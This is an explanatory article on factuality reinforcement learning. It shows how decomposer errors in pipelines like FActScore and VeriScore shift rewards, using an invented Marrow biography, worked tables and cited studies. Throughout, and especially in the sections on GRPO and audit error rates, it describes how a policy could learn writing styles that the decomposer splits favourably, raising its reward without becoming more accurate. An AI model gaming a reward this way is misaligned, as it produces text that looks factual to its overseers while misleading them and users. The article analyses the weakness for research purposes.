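# How claim decomposition errors can be exploited in factuality reinforcement learning

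## How does a written response become a factuality reward?

Language models often state false things in fluent prose, an error that researchers call hallucination. Reinforcement learning is one way to reduce it. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring a sum or a computer program is easy, because a machine can compare the result with the right answer or run the code. A page of biography has no answer key. It usually mixes true and false statements, often within one sentence, so marking the whole page right or wrong gives very little information.

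The usual solution is to decompose the response and then verify it. A second model, the decomposer, turns the response into a list of short claims. A third model, the verifier, compares each claim with retrieved evidence and labels it supported or unsupported. The score is the share of claims that are supported. Researchers built these pipelines to compare finished models. Using the score as a training target makes the quality of the claim list matter much more, because training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score, and the way a response splits into claims can raise it.

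### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks for a biography of Elspeth Marrow, a botanist invented for this purpose, and the policy writes:

> Elspeth Marrow was a Scottish botanist. She was born in Dundee in 1871. She studied at the University of Glasgow and later taught at a girls' school in Leith. In 1903 she published *Mosses of the Tay*, which won the Kirkwood Medal. She died in Perth.

In Marrow's invented world her birth year was 1874, she never taught in Leith, the book came out in 1908 and it won nothing. The rest is true. A careful person who gives every separate piece of information its own line would write this list:

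| | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elspeth Marrow was Scottish. | supported |
| 2 | Elspeth Marrow was a botanist. | supported |
| 3 | Elspeth Marrow was born in Dundee. | supported |
| 4 | Elspeth Marrow was born in 1871. | unsupported |
| 5 | Elspeth Marrow studied at the University of Glasgow. | supported |
| 6 | Elspeth Marrow taught at a girls' school in Leith. | unsupported |
| 7 | Elspeth Marrow published *Mosses of the Tay*. | supported |
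| 8 | *Mosses of the Tay* appeared in 1903. | unsupported |
| 9 | *Mosses of the Tay* won the Kirkwood Medal. | unsupported |
| 10 | Elspeth Marrow died in Perth. | supported |

Such a list, written by a careful human under a fixed convention, is the reference decomposition. The items that a decomposer actually produces are extracted claims, and they need not match it. Write F for the number of extracted claims that the verifier labels supported and T for the number of extracted claims in all. Factual precision is then

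$$\text{precision} = \frac{F}{T}$$

and for the list above it is 6/10, or 0.6.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the formula in this form in *FActScore* and applied it to biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence. They scored units smaller than a sentence because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information. They called these units atomic facts, each a short sentence conveying one piece of information.

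The definition explicitly assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim has equal weight, and that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because they satisfy these assumptions fairly well.

The calculation gives every claim equal weight, so Marrow's nationality counts for as much as her medal. In one annotated example in *FActScore*, a sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia's television appearances yields both the claim that she appeared in a programme named ASAP and the claim that ASAP is a TV show. Each claim adds one to F and one to T.

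The score also doesn't penalize omissions. A response that consisted only of Marrow's first sentence would have a precision of 2/2, and Min and colleagues say that a model that writes fewer facts may score higher. The formula is applied to the list as given, and the three assumptions don't cover whether the list is faithful to the text. Min and colleagues judged the machine-made lists close to human ones, although their annotators revised some of them.

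In FActScore's procedure, software splits the response into sentences and sends each one on its own to the decomposer (originally InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model). *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), which rebuilt the system with open models, describes the remaining steps. A keyword search adds worked examples that resemble the sentence to the decomposer's prompt, so the decomposer may see different examples for two wordings of the same fact. For each extracted claim, a retriever fetches the five most relevant Wikipedia passages, and the verifier reads them with the claim and the question "True or False?". The program then calculates the share of claims the verifier marked "True".

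Because the decomposer processes one sentence at a time, it cannot identify who "she" is. From the last sentence of the biography it would extract "She died in Perth." This does little harm when the verifier has already been given the right Wikipedia article, but the claim is useless as a web search. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, so it needed claims that name their subject. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE keeps FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged and adds two steps. A language model first replaces vague references with names so that each claim makes sense without the text around it, which is known as decontextualisation. It then judges whether the claim is relevant enough to check. Each added step can also change or remove a claim before the response is scored.

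Song and colleagues built VeriScore to avoid both steps. Its decomposer reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it, up to one after it, and the user's question if there is one. It can therefore write "Elspeth Marrow died in Perth" on the first attempt.

VeriScore also extracts less than FActScore and SAFE, which break down everything in the text, including opinions, examples and hypotheticals. Its decomposer takes only verifiable claims, each of which describes one event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as its time and place. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of the method, adds that reliable external sources should be able to settle the claim. T therefore excludes advice, fiction and subjective opinion.

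That clause about modifiers affects the precision score. Song and colleagues treat "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as a single claim with three parts, which counts as supported only if the evidence supports every part. Under this convention, Marrow's birth in Dundee in 1871 is one claim, and it is unsupported because the year is wrong, even though the town is correct. "Scottish botanist" also becomes one claim, as does the publication of the book in 1903. This leaves seven claims instead of ten, of which three are fully supported, so precision falls from 0.6 to 0.43 even though the biography is the same and every verdict is right under its own convention. A reported precision of 0.6 therefore means little unless the reader knows how finely the decomposer splits the text. This property is called atomicity: the less information an extracted claim holds, the more atomic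 it is. From here on, the ten-claim list is the reference decomposition for Marrow.

VeriScore's verification step uses the extracted claim as the search query and reads up to ten results, so the decomposer's wording also affects which evidence turns up. VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whether the evidence contradicts it or is inconclusive. When human annotators labelled 320 claims for Song and colleagues, they found 176 supported, only 9 contradicted, and 135 inconclusive. Most of the inconclusive claims had some part that the search results did not address. In the Marrow example, the four unsupported claims are false, so the example does not involve search failures.

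To discourage very short answers, VeriScore takes the harmonic mean of precision and a measure of recall borrowed from SAFE. Recall is F/K, capped at 1, where K is a typical number of claims for the kind of question. Song and colleagues set K to 26 for biographies, so Marrow's recall would be 6/26 and the combined score 0.33. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its primary metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

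### From a measurement to a reward

A metric that takes minutes per response is too slow for training that must score new responses at every step. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (ICML 2026), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewrote VeriScore to run the requests for all sentences in parallel, which cut the average time per response from two minutes to under five seconds. During training, a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, both extracts and verifies the claims.

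Their reward for a response is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats the reference answer}]$$

with a flat −1 for any response that breaks the required format of a reasoning passage followed by an answer. F and T come from the answer alone, so claims in the reasoning passage go unchecked.

The first term is factual precision with one added to the denominator. Chen and colleagues say they add the one to avoid division by zero, but it also lowers the scores of short responses more than those of long ones. An answer with one claim, which is supported, gets 1/2, whereas an answer with fifty claims, all supported, gets 50/51. For the Marrow biography the term is 6/11, about 0.545.

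The second term rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. Because of the logarithm, each further supported claim adds less than the last. With natural logarithms, the seventh supported claim adds 0.134λ and the fifty-first adds 0.019λ.

The third term is a rather coarse relevance check. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes its own answer to the prompt and then judges whether that answer or the policy's is better. The indicator is 1 if the policy's answer wins and 0 otherwise. This comparison does not assess individual claims, so an answer with some padding can still win.

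The weights λ and μ set how much the two additions count. Chen and colleagues tried several settings because precision alone had led to less relevant answers. Their main model uses λ = 0, which switches off the detail term, and μ = 0.1. The Marrow biography then gets a reward of 0.645 if it wins the comparison and 0.545 if it loses. Winning adds 0.1, slightly more than the 1/11 (0.091) it would gain from correcting one false claim.

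### Several answers to one prompt

Online reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy as it currently stands, scores them, updates the policy and samples again. Chen and colleagues use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses. The group-relative advantage of a response is its reward minus the mean reward of the group:

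$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how far one update can move the policy. Chen and colleagues sample four responses per prompt. Here is an invented group for the Marrow prompt, scored with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1:

| Response | F | T | Wins comparison? | Reward | Advantage |
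|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biography above | 6 | 10 | yes | 0.645 | +0.039 |
| A more accurate one | 8 | 10 | no | 0.727 | +0.120 |
| A less accurate one | 5 | 10 | yes | 0.555 | −0.052 |
| One half as long | 3 | 5 | no | 0.500 | −0.107 |

The first and last responses have the same precision, yet the update favours one and discourages the other.

Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. The verifier has labelled ten separate claims, but the policy never receives those labels, so the false sentence about the Kirkwood Medal gets the same small positive reinforcement as the true one about Perth. Training can separate them only over many groups in which responses with the false sentence tend to score lower than responses without it. A stylistic feature that tends to produce a favourable claim list would be reinforced in the same way.

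Subtracting the mean cancels any error that the decomposer adds equally to all four rewards, so the advantages do not change. If the decomposer adds an error δ to only one response's reward, that response's advantage rises by three quarters of δ, and each of the other three falls by a quarter of δ. A decomposer with a large average error can therefore do little damage to training if the error is similar across responses, but even one that is nearly right on average can change what the policy learns if its errors depend on how a response is written.

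The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises this step because it weights questions differently in the objective, and Chen and colleagues follow that paper in leaving it out. Leaving it out probably helps when the factuality score is noisy, because if four responses are about equally good, dividing by a small standard deviation would amplify any small differences the decomposer had introduced.

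### Choosing pairs in advance

Earlier work on factuality training mostly used the scores offline, to select training examples before training began. For comparison, Chen and colleagues built a version of this with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other. They sampled ten responses for each prompt, scored them all with VeriScore and kept the pair with the widest gap in factual precision. The gap had to exceed 0.1, and the lengths of the two responses could differ by no more than about 10%. They limited the length difference because more factual responses tend to be shorter, and the model would otherwise have learned to write shorter responses. Among the four Marrow responses, this procedure would pair the more accurate biography (0.8) with the less accurate one (0.5) if their lengths were close enough, and discard the other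 two.

Offline selection is also exposed to decomposition errors. The widest score gap among ten responses is probably partly due to luck, with the decomposer producing a generous list of claims for one response and a harsh list for the other. But all ten responses come from the model before DPO, so the pairs cannot include a style that this model never produces, however well it would score. *DeepSeekMath* reports the same distinction in mathematics, where online sampling performed similarly to offline sampling early in training and pulled ahead later, as the policy's outputs moved away from those of the starting model. Under a factuality reward, the outputs can shift towards better facts or towards prose that the decomposer happens to split into claims favourably. A style that scores well becomes more common in the next round of samples, and the pipeline then scores it again.

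## What mistakes do decomposers make, and how often?

A decomposer can go wrong in four ways, each of them a difference between the list it produces and the reference decomposition. Here is one example of each from the Marrow biography:

| Error | Reference decomposition | Decomposer's list |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | *Mosses of the Tay* won the Kirkwood Medal. | (nothing) |
| Merge | Elspeth Marrow was born in Dundee. Elspeth Marrow was born in 1871. | Elspeth Marrow was born in Dundee in 1871. |
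| Split | Elspeth Marrow studied at the University of Glasgow. | Elspeth Marrow went to university. Elspeth Marrow's university was the University of Glasgow. |
| Paraphrase | Elspeth Marrow studied at the University of Glasgow. | Elspeth Marrow graduated from the University of Glasgow. |

A drop leaves a claim out, a merge joins several claims into one, and a split cuts one claim into several. A paraphrase rewords a claim in a way that changes its meaning, and it is the easiest of the four to miss. For example, the biography states only that Marrow studied at Glasgow, which doesn't imply that Marrow took a degree there. Outright inventions belong with paraphrases because they also add something to the list that the response never stated.

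Omitting part of a sentence can also change the meaning of what remains. For *WiCE*, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences and the web pages they cite, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 split a sentence stating that before Clijsters and Henin established themselves, the tennis player Dominique Van Roost was the only Belgian ever ranked in the top ten. GPT-3.5 dropped the opening clause, leaving the much stronger claim that she was the only Belgian ever to reach the top ten.

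Merging several facts into one claim can also mislead the verifier. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) analyzed the errors of its own trained decomposer and found that the verifier tended to accept claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

### Why no list is uniquely correct

All four definitions depend on the choice of reference, and researchers have no agreed definition of "atomic" to guide that choice. Under VeriScore's convention, for example, the merged birth claim in the table is correct, and separating it into two claims would count as a split.

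Even the ten-claim list omits the order of events in the biography, which places Marrow's teaching after her studies. A convention that counted this order would add an eleventh claim, which would be unsupported because she never taught in Leith, and precision would fall from 0.6 to 0.55.

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split sentences until each claim stated one property of one thing, or one relation between two things. They took this rule from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and a related approach in linguistics, and split 21 example sentences by hand. "Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea in 1967" became five claims: he was born, his birth was in Gongju, it was in South Korea, it was in 1967, and Gongju is in South Korea. Split the same way, Marrow's birth would take three claims instead of two.

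The rule has some odd results, such as a claim, drawn from a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, that he was born before the year of his Apollo 11 mission. Careful people also make mistakes. One of the hand-written lists dates the film *Parasite* to 2009, but the date in the original sentence is 2019.

Models that imitate such examples list far fewer claims than the examples do. For a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy, Wanner and colleagues wrote fifteen claims by hand. InstructGPT produced eight when prompted with their examples, six with FActScore's prompt and five with WiCE's. They also ran each method on 6,000 biographies, written by 12 language models about 500 people each. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 with WiCE's prompt to 43.5 with their own.

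The examples in the prompt seem to matter more than the instruction. Two of the prompts have the same examples, but one asks for "independent facts" and the other asks for as much splitting as possible. They produced averages of 32.6 and 32.9 claims, and nearly identical lists for a sentence about the mathematician John Nash.

The best level of detail also depends on the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that some verifiers did not perform best at the level of detail the decomposer supplied. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested this on sentences from WiCE, asking for one supported-or-unsupported verdict on each sentence. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported sentences. With AlignScore, a weak verifier, splitting sentences using FActScore's method raised balanced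 accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9%. With the stronger MiniCheck, the same method lowered it from 80.0% to 71.1%.

### DecompScore

Without a reference list for every text, it is still possible to check whether each extracted claim follows from the sentence it came from. Wanner and colleagues built a measure called DecompScore on that check. It reuses FActScore's procedure but gives the verifier the original sentence as evidence instead of Wikipedia. If $S_i$ is the number of extracted claims from passage $i$ that their source sentences support, then over $N$ passages

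$$\text{DecompScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i$$

Wanner and colleagues prefer the method with the highest value, reasoning that a list that splits the passage finely and covers all of it will contain more claims. They add that the best value for a given passage is hard to determine.

For the Marrow biography, the reference list scores 10. Dropping the medal lowers the score to 9, and so does merging the birth claims. The paraphrase also scores 9, because the sentence doesn't support "graduated". The split scores 11. The measure therefore can't distinguish the first three errors from one another, and it scores the fourth error higher than the reference list.

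These are the averages for the 6,000 biographies:

| Method | Claims per biography | Claims that follow from the sentence | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 93.9% | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Prompt asking for as much splitting as possible | 32.9 | 97.2% | 32.1 | 34.9% |
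| Grammatical parser, with a model tidying its output | 33.2 | 86.0% | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 42.3 | 33.0% |

Between 2% and 6% of the claims that a prompted language model produces aren't supported by the original sentence. The parser did much worse. It turned the phrase "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", and produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from the Nash sentence.

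Redundancy is harder to see in these figures. FActScore's prompt produced nine claims from the Nash sentence, and DecompScore counts all nine as good because each follows from the sentence. But later claims often repeat details from earlier ones and add to them. For example, the list says that Nash earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics, then that he earned both degrees in mathematics, then that he earned both degrees from the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Five of the nine claims include the bachelor's degree. Wanner and colleagues object to this pattern because one wrong detail makes every later claim that repeats it unsupported, which hides where the mistake is.

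WiCE's prompt and Wanner and colleagues' prompt give the same average FActScore, 33.0% (last column), although one produces more than twice as many claims as the other. However, switching from the coarser prompt to the finer one lowers the score of GPT-4's biographies from 54.8% to 51.1% and raises the score of those by StableLM, a much weaker model, from 11.6% to 13.8%. Some of this may come from FActScore's penalty for short responses, which a method that extracts few claims probably triggers more often. The parser scores ChatGPT (36.8%) above GPT-4 (35.6%), while every other method scores GPT-4 higher. The effect of a decomposer on the score therefore depends partly on which model wrote the text, and shifts that differ between responses do not cancel in GRPO.

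### Errors counted against human judgement

DecompScore uses a model to judge the claims, but Kamoi and colleagues used crowdworkers. The workers checked the lists of claims that Claim-Split, the method behind WiCE's prompt, had produced for 700 Wikipedia sentences. For 92.3% of the sentences, the list covered all the information, and 97.7% of the individual claims were faithful to the sentence. Decomposition errors of either kind affected 8.6% of the sentences. If errors occurred independently at that rate, the decomposition of a five-sentence text like the Marrow biography would contain at least one about 36% of the time.

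The true rate may well be higher. As Wanner and colleagues point out, the crowdworkers were instructed to overlook claims that could be split further, so merges did not count as errors. Kamoi and colleagues had already discarded every sentence that Claim-Split left whole or cut into more than six claims. This removed 19% of the sentences then remaining in the development set, which may have included some of those with the worst lists of claims.

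Kamoi and colleagues then sorted 30 of the mistakes by type. One mistake could have several labels, and ten fitted no category.

| Type of mistake | Mistakes with this label (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Missing intermediate clause | 5 |
| Missing details | 4 |
| Over-splitting | 4 |
| Missing first clause | 3 |
| Misread grammar | 3 |
| Missing parenthesis | 2 |
| Missing item joined by "and" | 2 |

Most of the labels describe omitted information. Kamoi and colleagues expected better examples in the prompt to fix the simpler omissions, such as lost parentheses, but thought others would be harder to fix. One sentence describes Howard as living in London with his wife Cerys, a doctor. The model listed a claim that Howard's wife Cerys is a doctor, but none that he lives with her. It needed the phrase "his wife Cerys" for both claims and used it for only one. Over-splitting can also lose information.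 Another sentence describes Elisabeth Murdoch setting up a company after she quit as a broadcaster. Claim-Split listed the company and the resignation separately and dropped the word "after".

Comparisons with human-written claims suggest that decomposers split sentences too finely more often than too coarsely. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT produced more claims than human annotators for 48 of 277 sentences, fewer for 18, and the same number for 211. For those 211 sentences, the two sets of claims were also worded similarly, with a word overlap of 0.88.

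The most common errors depend on the decomposer's purpose. Hu and colleagues examined texts that a verifier judged correctly as a whole but incorrectly after decomposition. They sorted the causes into omitted context, ambiguous claims, over-decomposition and altered meaning. Omissions correspond to drops, over-decomposition to splits and altered meaning to paraphrases, while ambiguity is a problem of context. The scheme has no category for merges, probably because the verifier had judged all the undivided texts correctly and a merged claim is closer to the undivided text.

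They then had GPT-4o label the errors in FActScore's and VeriScore's lists. FActScore's decomposer over-split far more than VeriScore's, which tended to leave out context. Their example, a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter aircraft, shows both tendencies. FActScore's list includes "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't identify the aircraft or what the factor affects. VeriScore's list omits the sentence about what the aircraft's success depends on. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from the MedScore project on medical answers, where FActScore produced redundant, incomplete and invented claims and VeriScore often left things out.

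GPT-4o's labels are a model's judgments, but Hu and colleagues tested their value by giving the detected errors back to the decomposer and asking for a revised list. On FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers with human labels, this raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's decomposer, but only from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's. On a set of political claims, FActScore's gain was half a point. At least on FELM, then, the detected errors were real and lowered accuracy. The effect would probably be smaller under factual precision, because Hu and colleagues combine the claims into a single verdict with a harmonic mean, which lets one poorly supported claim greatly lower the verdict for the whole text.

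### Too little context and too much

Decontextualisation is the usual fix for ambiguous claims, but it can cause errors of its own. Hu and colleagues list three common forms of ambiguity in extracted claims: a pronoun with no referent, a vague phrase such as "this event", and an incomplete name. In their data, splitting an already short sentence further made ambiguity more frequent. Kartáč and colleagues cite *Molecular Facts* (2024), by Gunjal and Durrett, for the view that atomic claims are the wrong unit for verification because they tend to be too fragmented and lack context.

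Adding context can also introduce errors. Suppose a decomposer made clear which Marrow it meant by writing "Elspeth Marrow, the Scottish botanist born in Dundee in 1871, died in Perth." The claim now stands on its own, but it repeats three details from elsewhere on the list, and one of them, the birth year, is wrong. That error makes the claim about her death unsupported. If the decomposer treated all ten claims this way, the wrong year would appear in every one.

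A claim should include only as much context as it needs to identify its subject. "Elspeth Marrow" is enough if only one person has that name. If two people do, the claim also needs "the botanist", and the decomposer needs information about the other Marrow to recognise this. Decomposers can easily include slightly too much or too little context, and can make both mistakes in a single list of claims.

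### How much do errors move a score?

Most of the evidence so far comes from decomposers that are several years old. Kartáč and colleagues checked a recent one, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their pipeline scores answers to veterinary questions. It gives the decomposer the preceding part of the answer, back to the last heading, so that the decomposer can resolve references. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote the answers. The researchers examined 120 random segments, most about a sentence long, and found problems in 11 (9%).

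| Problem | Segments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning | 5 | The text links early death to old age combined with a brain lesion; the list also links it to each factor alone. |
| Incomplete splitting | 3 | One claim contains both a drug's dose and how often to give it. |
| Unresolved reference | 2 | A claim begins "The same cohort", with no indication of which cohort. |
| Uninformative claim | 1 | A claim states that the evidence is "the most current". |

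They found no omissions and no inventions, though the absence of omissions partly reflects labelling. In two of the five cases of changed meaning, the list lost the causal link between a conclusion and the reasons for it, which Hu and colleagues would have counted as an omission. Error rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, even when the totals are as similar as 8.6% and 9%.

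To measure how the errors affected the score, Kartáč and colleagues corrected the 11 lists by hand and reran the rest of the pipeline. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, moved up or down by an average of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.118). Averaged over all 120 segments, including the 109 that needed no correction, the change was 0.006. The researchers conclude that the problems are mostly minor.

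That seems fair for evaluating finished answers, which was their purpose. But the individual scores varied more than the average suggests. After correction, four scores stayed the same, five fell and two rose. The faulty lists had therefore produced higher scores more often than lower ones, though seven changes are too few to show a general tendency. The largest change was one segment's drop from 1.000 to 0.733, and two other scores moved by more than 0.13.

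These figures do not translate directly into changes in factual precision. The VetScore pipeline checks claims against the excerpts the answer cites and weights each claim by how much harm a mistake could do, so an error in a claim about a drug dose counts for far more than one about study design. The segments are also short, with about four claims each, so the same error in a full-page answer would change the total much less.

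For training, the most important limit of these error rates is that they are all averages over existing text (Wikipedia sentences, biographies by twelve language models, and answers to veterinary questions). As far as is known, none of the writers had been trained against the decomposer being tested. The averages therefore put no upper bound on the error rate for text from a policy that has been rewarded for how its sentences split.

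A decomposer's error rate during training could rise far above the rate measured in an audit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a decomposer makes mistakes in 9% of sentences overall, but in 80% of those with a particular construction, which appears in 1% of sentences. An audit of 120 sentences would probably include at most one sentence with that construction. If the mistake tends to raise the score, training will make the construction more common. Once half of the policy's sentences contain it, the decomposer will make mistakes in about 44% of all its sentences, even though the decomposer itself hasn't changed.

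## How does a decomposition error change the reward if every verdict is right?

A response's reward can be wrong because the claim list is faulty, because the verifier mislabelled a claim, or both. To separate the two causes, imagine replacing each part of the pipeline with an ideal one. Let $D$ and $V$ be the decomposer and verifier in use, $D^*$ a decomposer that always writes the reference decomposition, and $V^*$ a verifier that labels every claim correctly. If $R(D,V)$ is the reward that a response gets from a given pair, then

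$$R(D,V) - R(D^*,V^*) = \underbrace{[R(D,V^*) - R(D^*,V^*)]}_{\text{decomposer's share}} + \underbrace{[R(D,V) - R(D,V^*)]}_{\text{verifier's share}}$$

The two $R(D,V^*)$ terms cancel, so the equation holds for any response and any reward. The decomposer's share is the error that remains when every verdict is right. *Reasoning-CV* (2025), a paper on fact-checking with reasoning models, makes a similar point about single judgments: after a bad decomposition, even optimal verdicts on the parts can produce a wrong verdict on the whole.

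The size of the decomposer's share depends on which decomposition is treated as ideal. VeriScore's convention gives the Marrow biography a precision of 3/7. A decomposer that follows this convention has a share of 3/7 − 6/10, or about −0.17, if the ideal is the ten-claim reference list, and zero if the ideal is VeriScore's own convention.

An ideal verifier also needs a convention for scoring unverified claims. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled 1,169 short claims, extracted from tweets about breaking news, as true, false or unverified. About 58% were true, 34% unverified and 8% false. The precision of this collection is 0.58 if an ideal verifier treats unverified claims as unsupported, as VeriScore does, and 0.87 if it leaves them out of the count.

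### The effect of each error on the Marrow biography

The reference list for the biography has F = 6 and T = 10. The table shows how various decomposer errors change the score when a perfect verifier labels the resulting list.

| What the decomposer does | F | T | F/T | F/(T+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the reference list | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Drops two false claims | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
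| Cuts each true claim in two | 12 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Cuts every claim in two | 12 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Merges the four false claims into one | 6 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Softens two false claims into true ones | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Merges two false claims with one true claim each | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Leaving out claims raises precision only if it removes false ones, such as the school in Leith and the Kirkwood Medal. If the decomposer left out two true claims instead, precision would fall to 4/8. Leaving out two claims at random leaves precision at 0.6 on average.

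Splitting claims raises the score when it increases the number of true claims by a larger proportion than the number of false ones. If the decomposer cuts every claim in two and both halves keep the original verdict, precision stays at 0.6. But part of a false claim can be true. "Elspeth Marrow was born in 1871" can become "Elspeth Marrow was born", which is true, and "Elspeth Marrow's birth was in 1871", which is false. Splitting the publication date claim in the same way would add a second true claim and raise precision to 8/12, or 0.67. A policy could get a similar benefit without a decomposition error by restating its true claims.

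Merging the four false claims produces the single claim that Marrow, born in 1871, taught at a girls' school in Leith and won the Kirkwood Medal for a book published in 1903. The verifier correctly rejects it, but the four mistakes now reduce the reward only as much as one would.

Softening is a paraphrase error in which the decomposer makes a claim vaguer than the original text. Suppose a biography gives the wrong years for Marrow's birth and the publication of her book, but the decomposer writes only that she was born in the 1870s and that the book appeared in the first decade of the twentieth century. The real dates are 1874 and 1908, so the verifier is right to accept both claims, even though the biography's dates are wrong.

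The value of one more error depends on how accurate the response already is. Writing $p$ for precision, the gains are:

| Single error | Gain in precision | Marrow biography (p = 0.6, T = 10) | More accurate response (p = 0.9, T = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a false claim | $p/(T-1)$ | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| Cut a true claim in two | $(1-p)/(T+1)$ | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Soften a false claim into a true one | $1/T$ | 0.100 | 0.100 |

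Merging two false claims into one has the same effect as dropping one of them. As a policy becomes more accurate, it gains less from favourable splits and more each time a false claim is dropped. At a given precision, these gains are smaller in longer responses.

The F/(T+1) column in the first table is the precision term from Chen and colleagues' reward. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an attempt to reproduce five training methods, rewrite it as

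$$\frac{F}{T+1} = p \cdot \frac{T}{T+1}$$

and point out that it rises with the number of claims when precision stays the same. Cutting every claim in two therefore raises this term from 0.55 to 0.57, even though plain precision does not change. The added one also breaks the tie between dropping two false claims and splitting all the true ones, in favour of splitting. The optional detail term would widen that gap. Splitting the true claims raises F from 6 to 12, which adds 0.62λ to the reward, while dropping false claims leaves F unchanged. In Chen and colleagues' main model λ is zero, so only the small effect of the denominator remains.

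### Half-true claims

When a decomposer merges a true claim with a false one, a perfect verifier rejects the merged claim. The years are wrong in both "Elspeth Marrow was born in Dundee in 1871" and "Elspeth Marrow published *Mosses of the Tay* in 1903", so the policy loses credit for the correct town and book, and precision falls to 4/8.

Akhter and colleagues' data are consistent with this effect. Of the tweets, 48% were true as a whole and 20% were false, compared with 58% and 8% of the short claims extracted from them. Some of the difference may come from the labelling, because the labels for whole tweets came from an older dataset.

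Mixed merging raises the score only if the verifier accepts half-true claims. If it accepts both of Marrow's, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. If it accepts each with probability $q$, the expected score is $(4+2q)/8$, which exceeds the unmerged score of 0.6 when $q$ is above 0.4. Merging therefore lowers the biography's expected score if the verifier wrongly accepts fewer than 40% of half-true claims.

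*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found in its error analysis that verifiers do make this mistake. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes another decomposition system, explains that when the evidence strongly supports two parts of a three-part claim, that support can overwhelm the contradiction in the third. In its example, the false part concerns the direction in which certain neurons degenerate, and checking that part separately led to the correct verdict. The separate check corrects the verdict on the whole claim if one refuted part is enough to refute it. But under a majority vote, which *CREDENCE* describes elsewhere as its rule, the two supported parts would outvote the false one. Neither paper's error analysis estimates $q$.

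Half-true claims also show why the order of substitution matters in the identity. Suppose the verifier in use accepts all half-true claims and makes no other mistakes. The reference list contains no half-true claims, so this verifier gives it the correct score of 0.6. The four possible pairings are:

| | Perfect verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reference list | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| List with two mixed merges | 0.50 | 0.75 |

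The total error is +0.15. In the identity, the decomposer contributes −0.10 and the verifier +0.25. But if we measure the decomposer's effect with the lenient verifier still in place, the decomposer contributes all +0.15 and the verifier nothing. Both calculations are correct, because the merges would lower the score under a perfect verifier but raise it under the lenient one.

Studies of real pipelines have measured different parts of this table. Kartáč and colleagues corrected faulty claim lists by hand but kept their own verifier, so their average change of 0.07 corresponds to $R(D,V) - R(D^*,V)$. This is not exactly the decomposer's share as the identity defines it, which requires correct verdicts on both versions of each list.

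Akhter and colleagues held the claim lists fixed and asked a model to judge the whole tweet, giving it either the annotators' labels for the extracted claims or labels predicted by another model. This isolates the effect of wrong verdicts, but on a true-or-false judgment rather than a precision score. Labels of "unverified" did less damage than confident wrong ones. That result might not carry over to factual precision, where labeling a true claim "unverified" lowers the score exactly as much as labeling it "false".

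### An all-or-nothing reward

Some rewards are a single pass or fail instead of the share of claims that are supported. *Only Say What You Know* uses both kinds in its comparison runs, a continuous VeriScore reward and a binary reward based on retrieved evidence. A binary reward doesn't have to use extracted claims, but a designer could compute one from a claim list by giving a response 1 if every extracted claim is supported and 0 otherwise.

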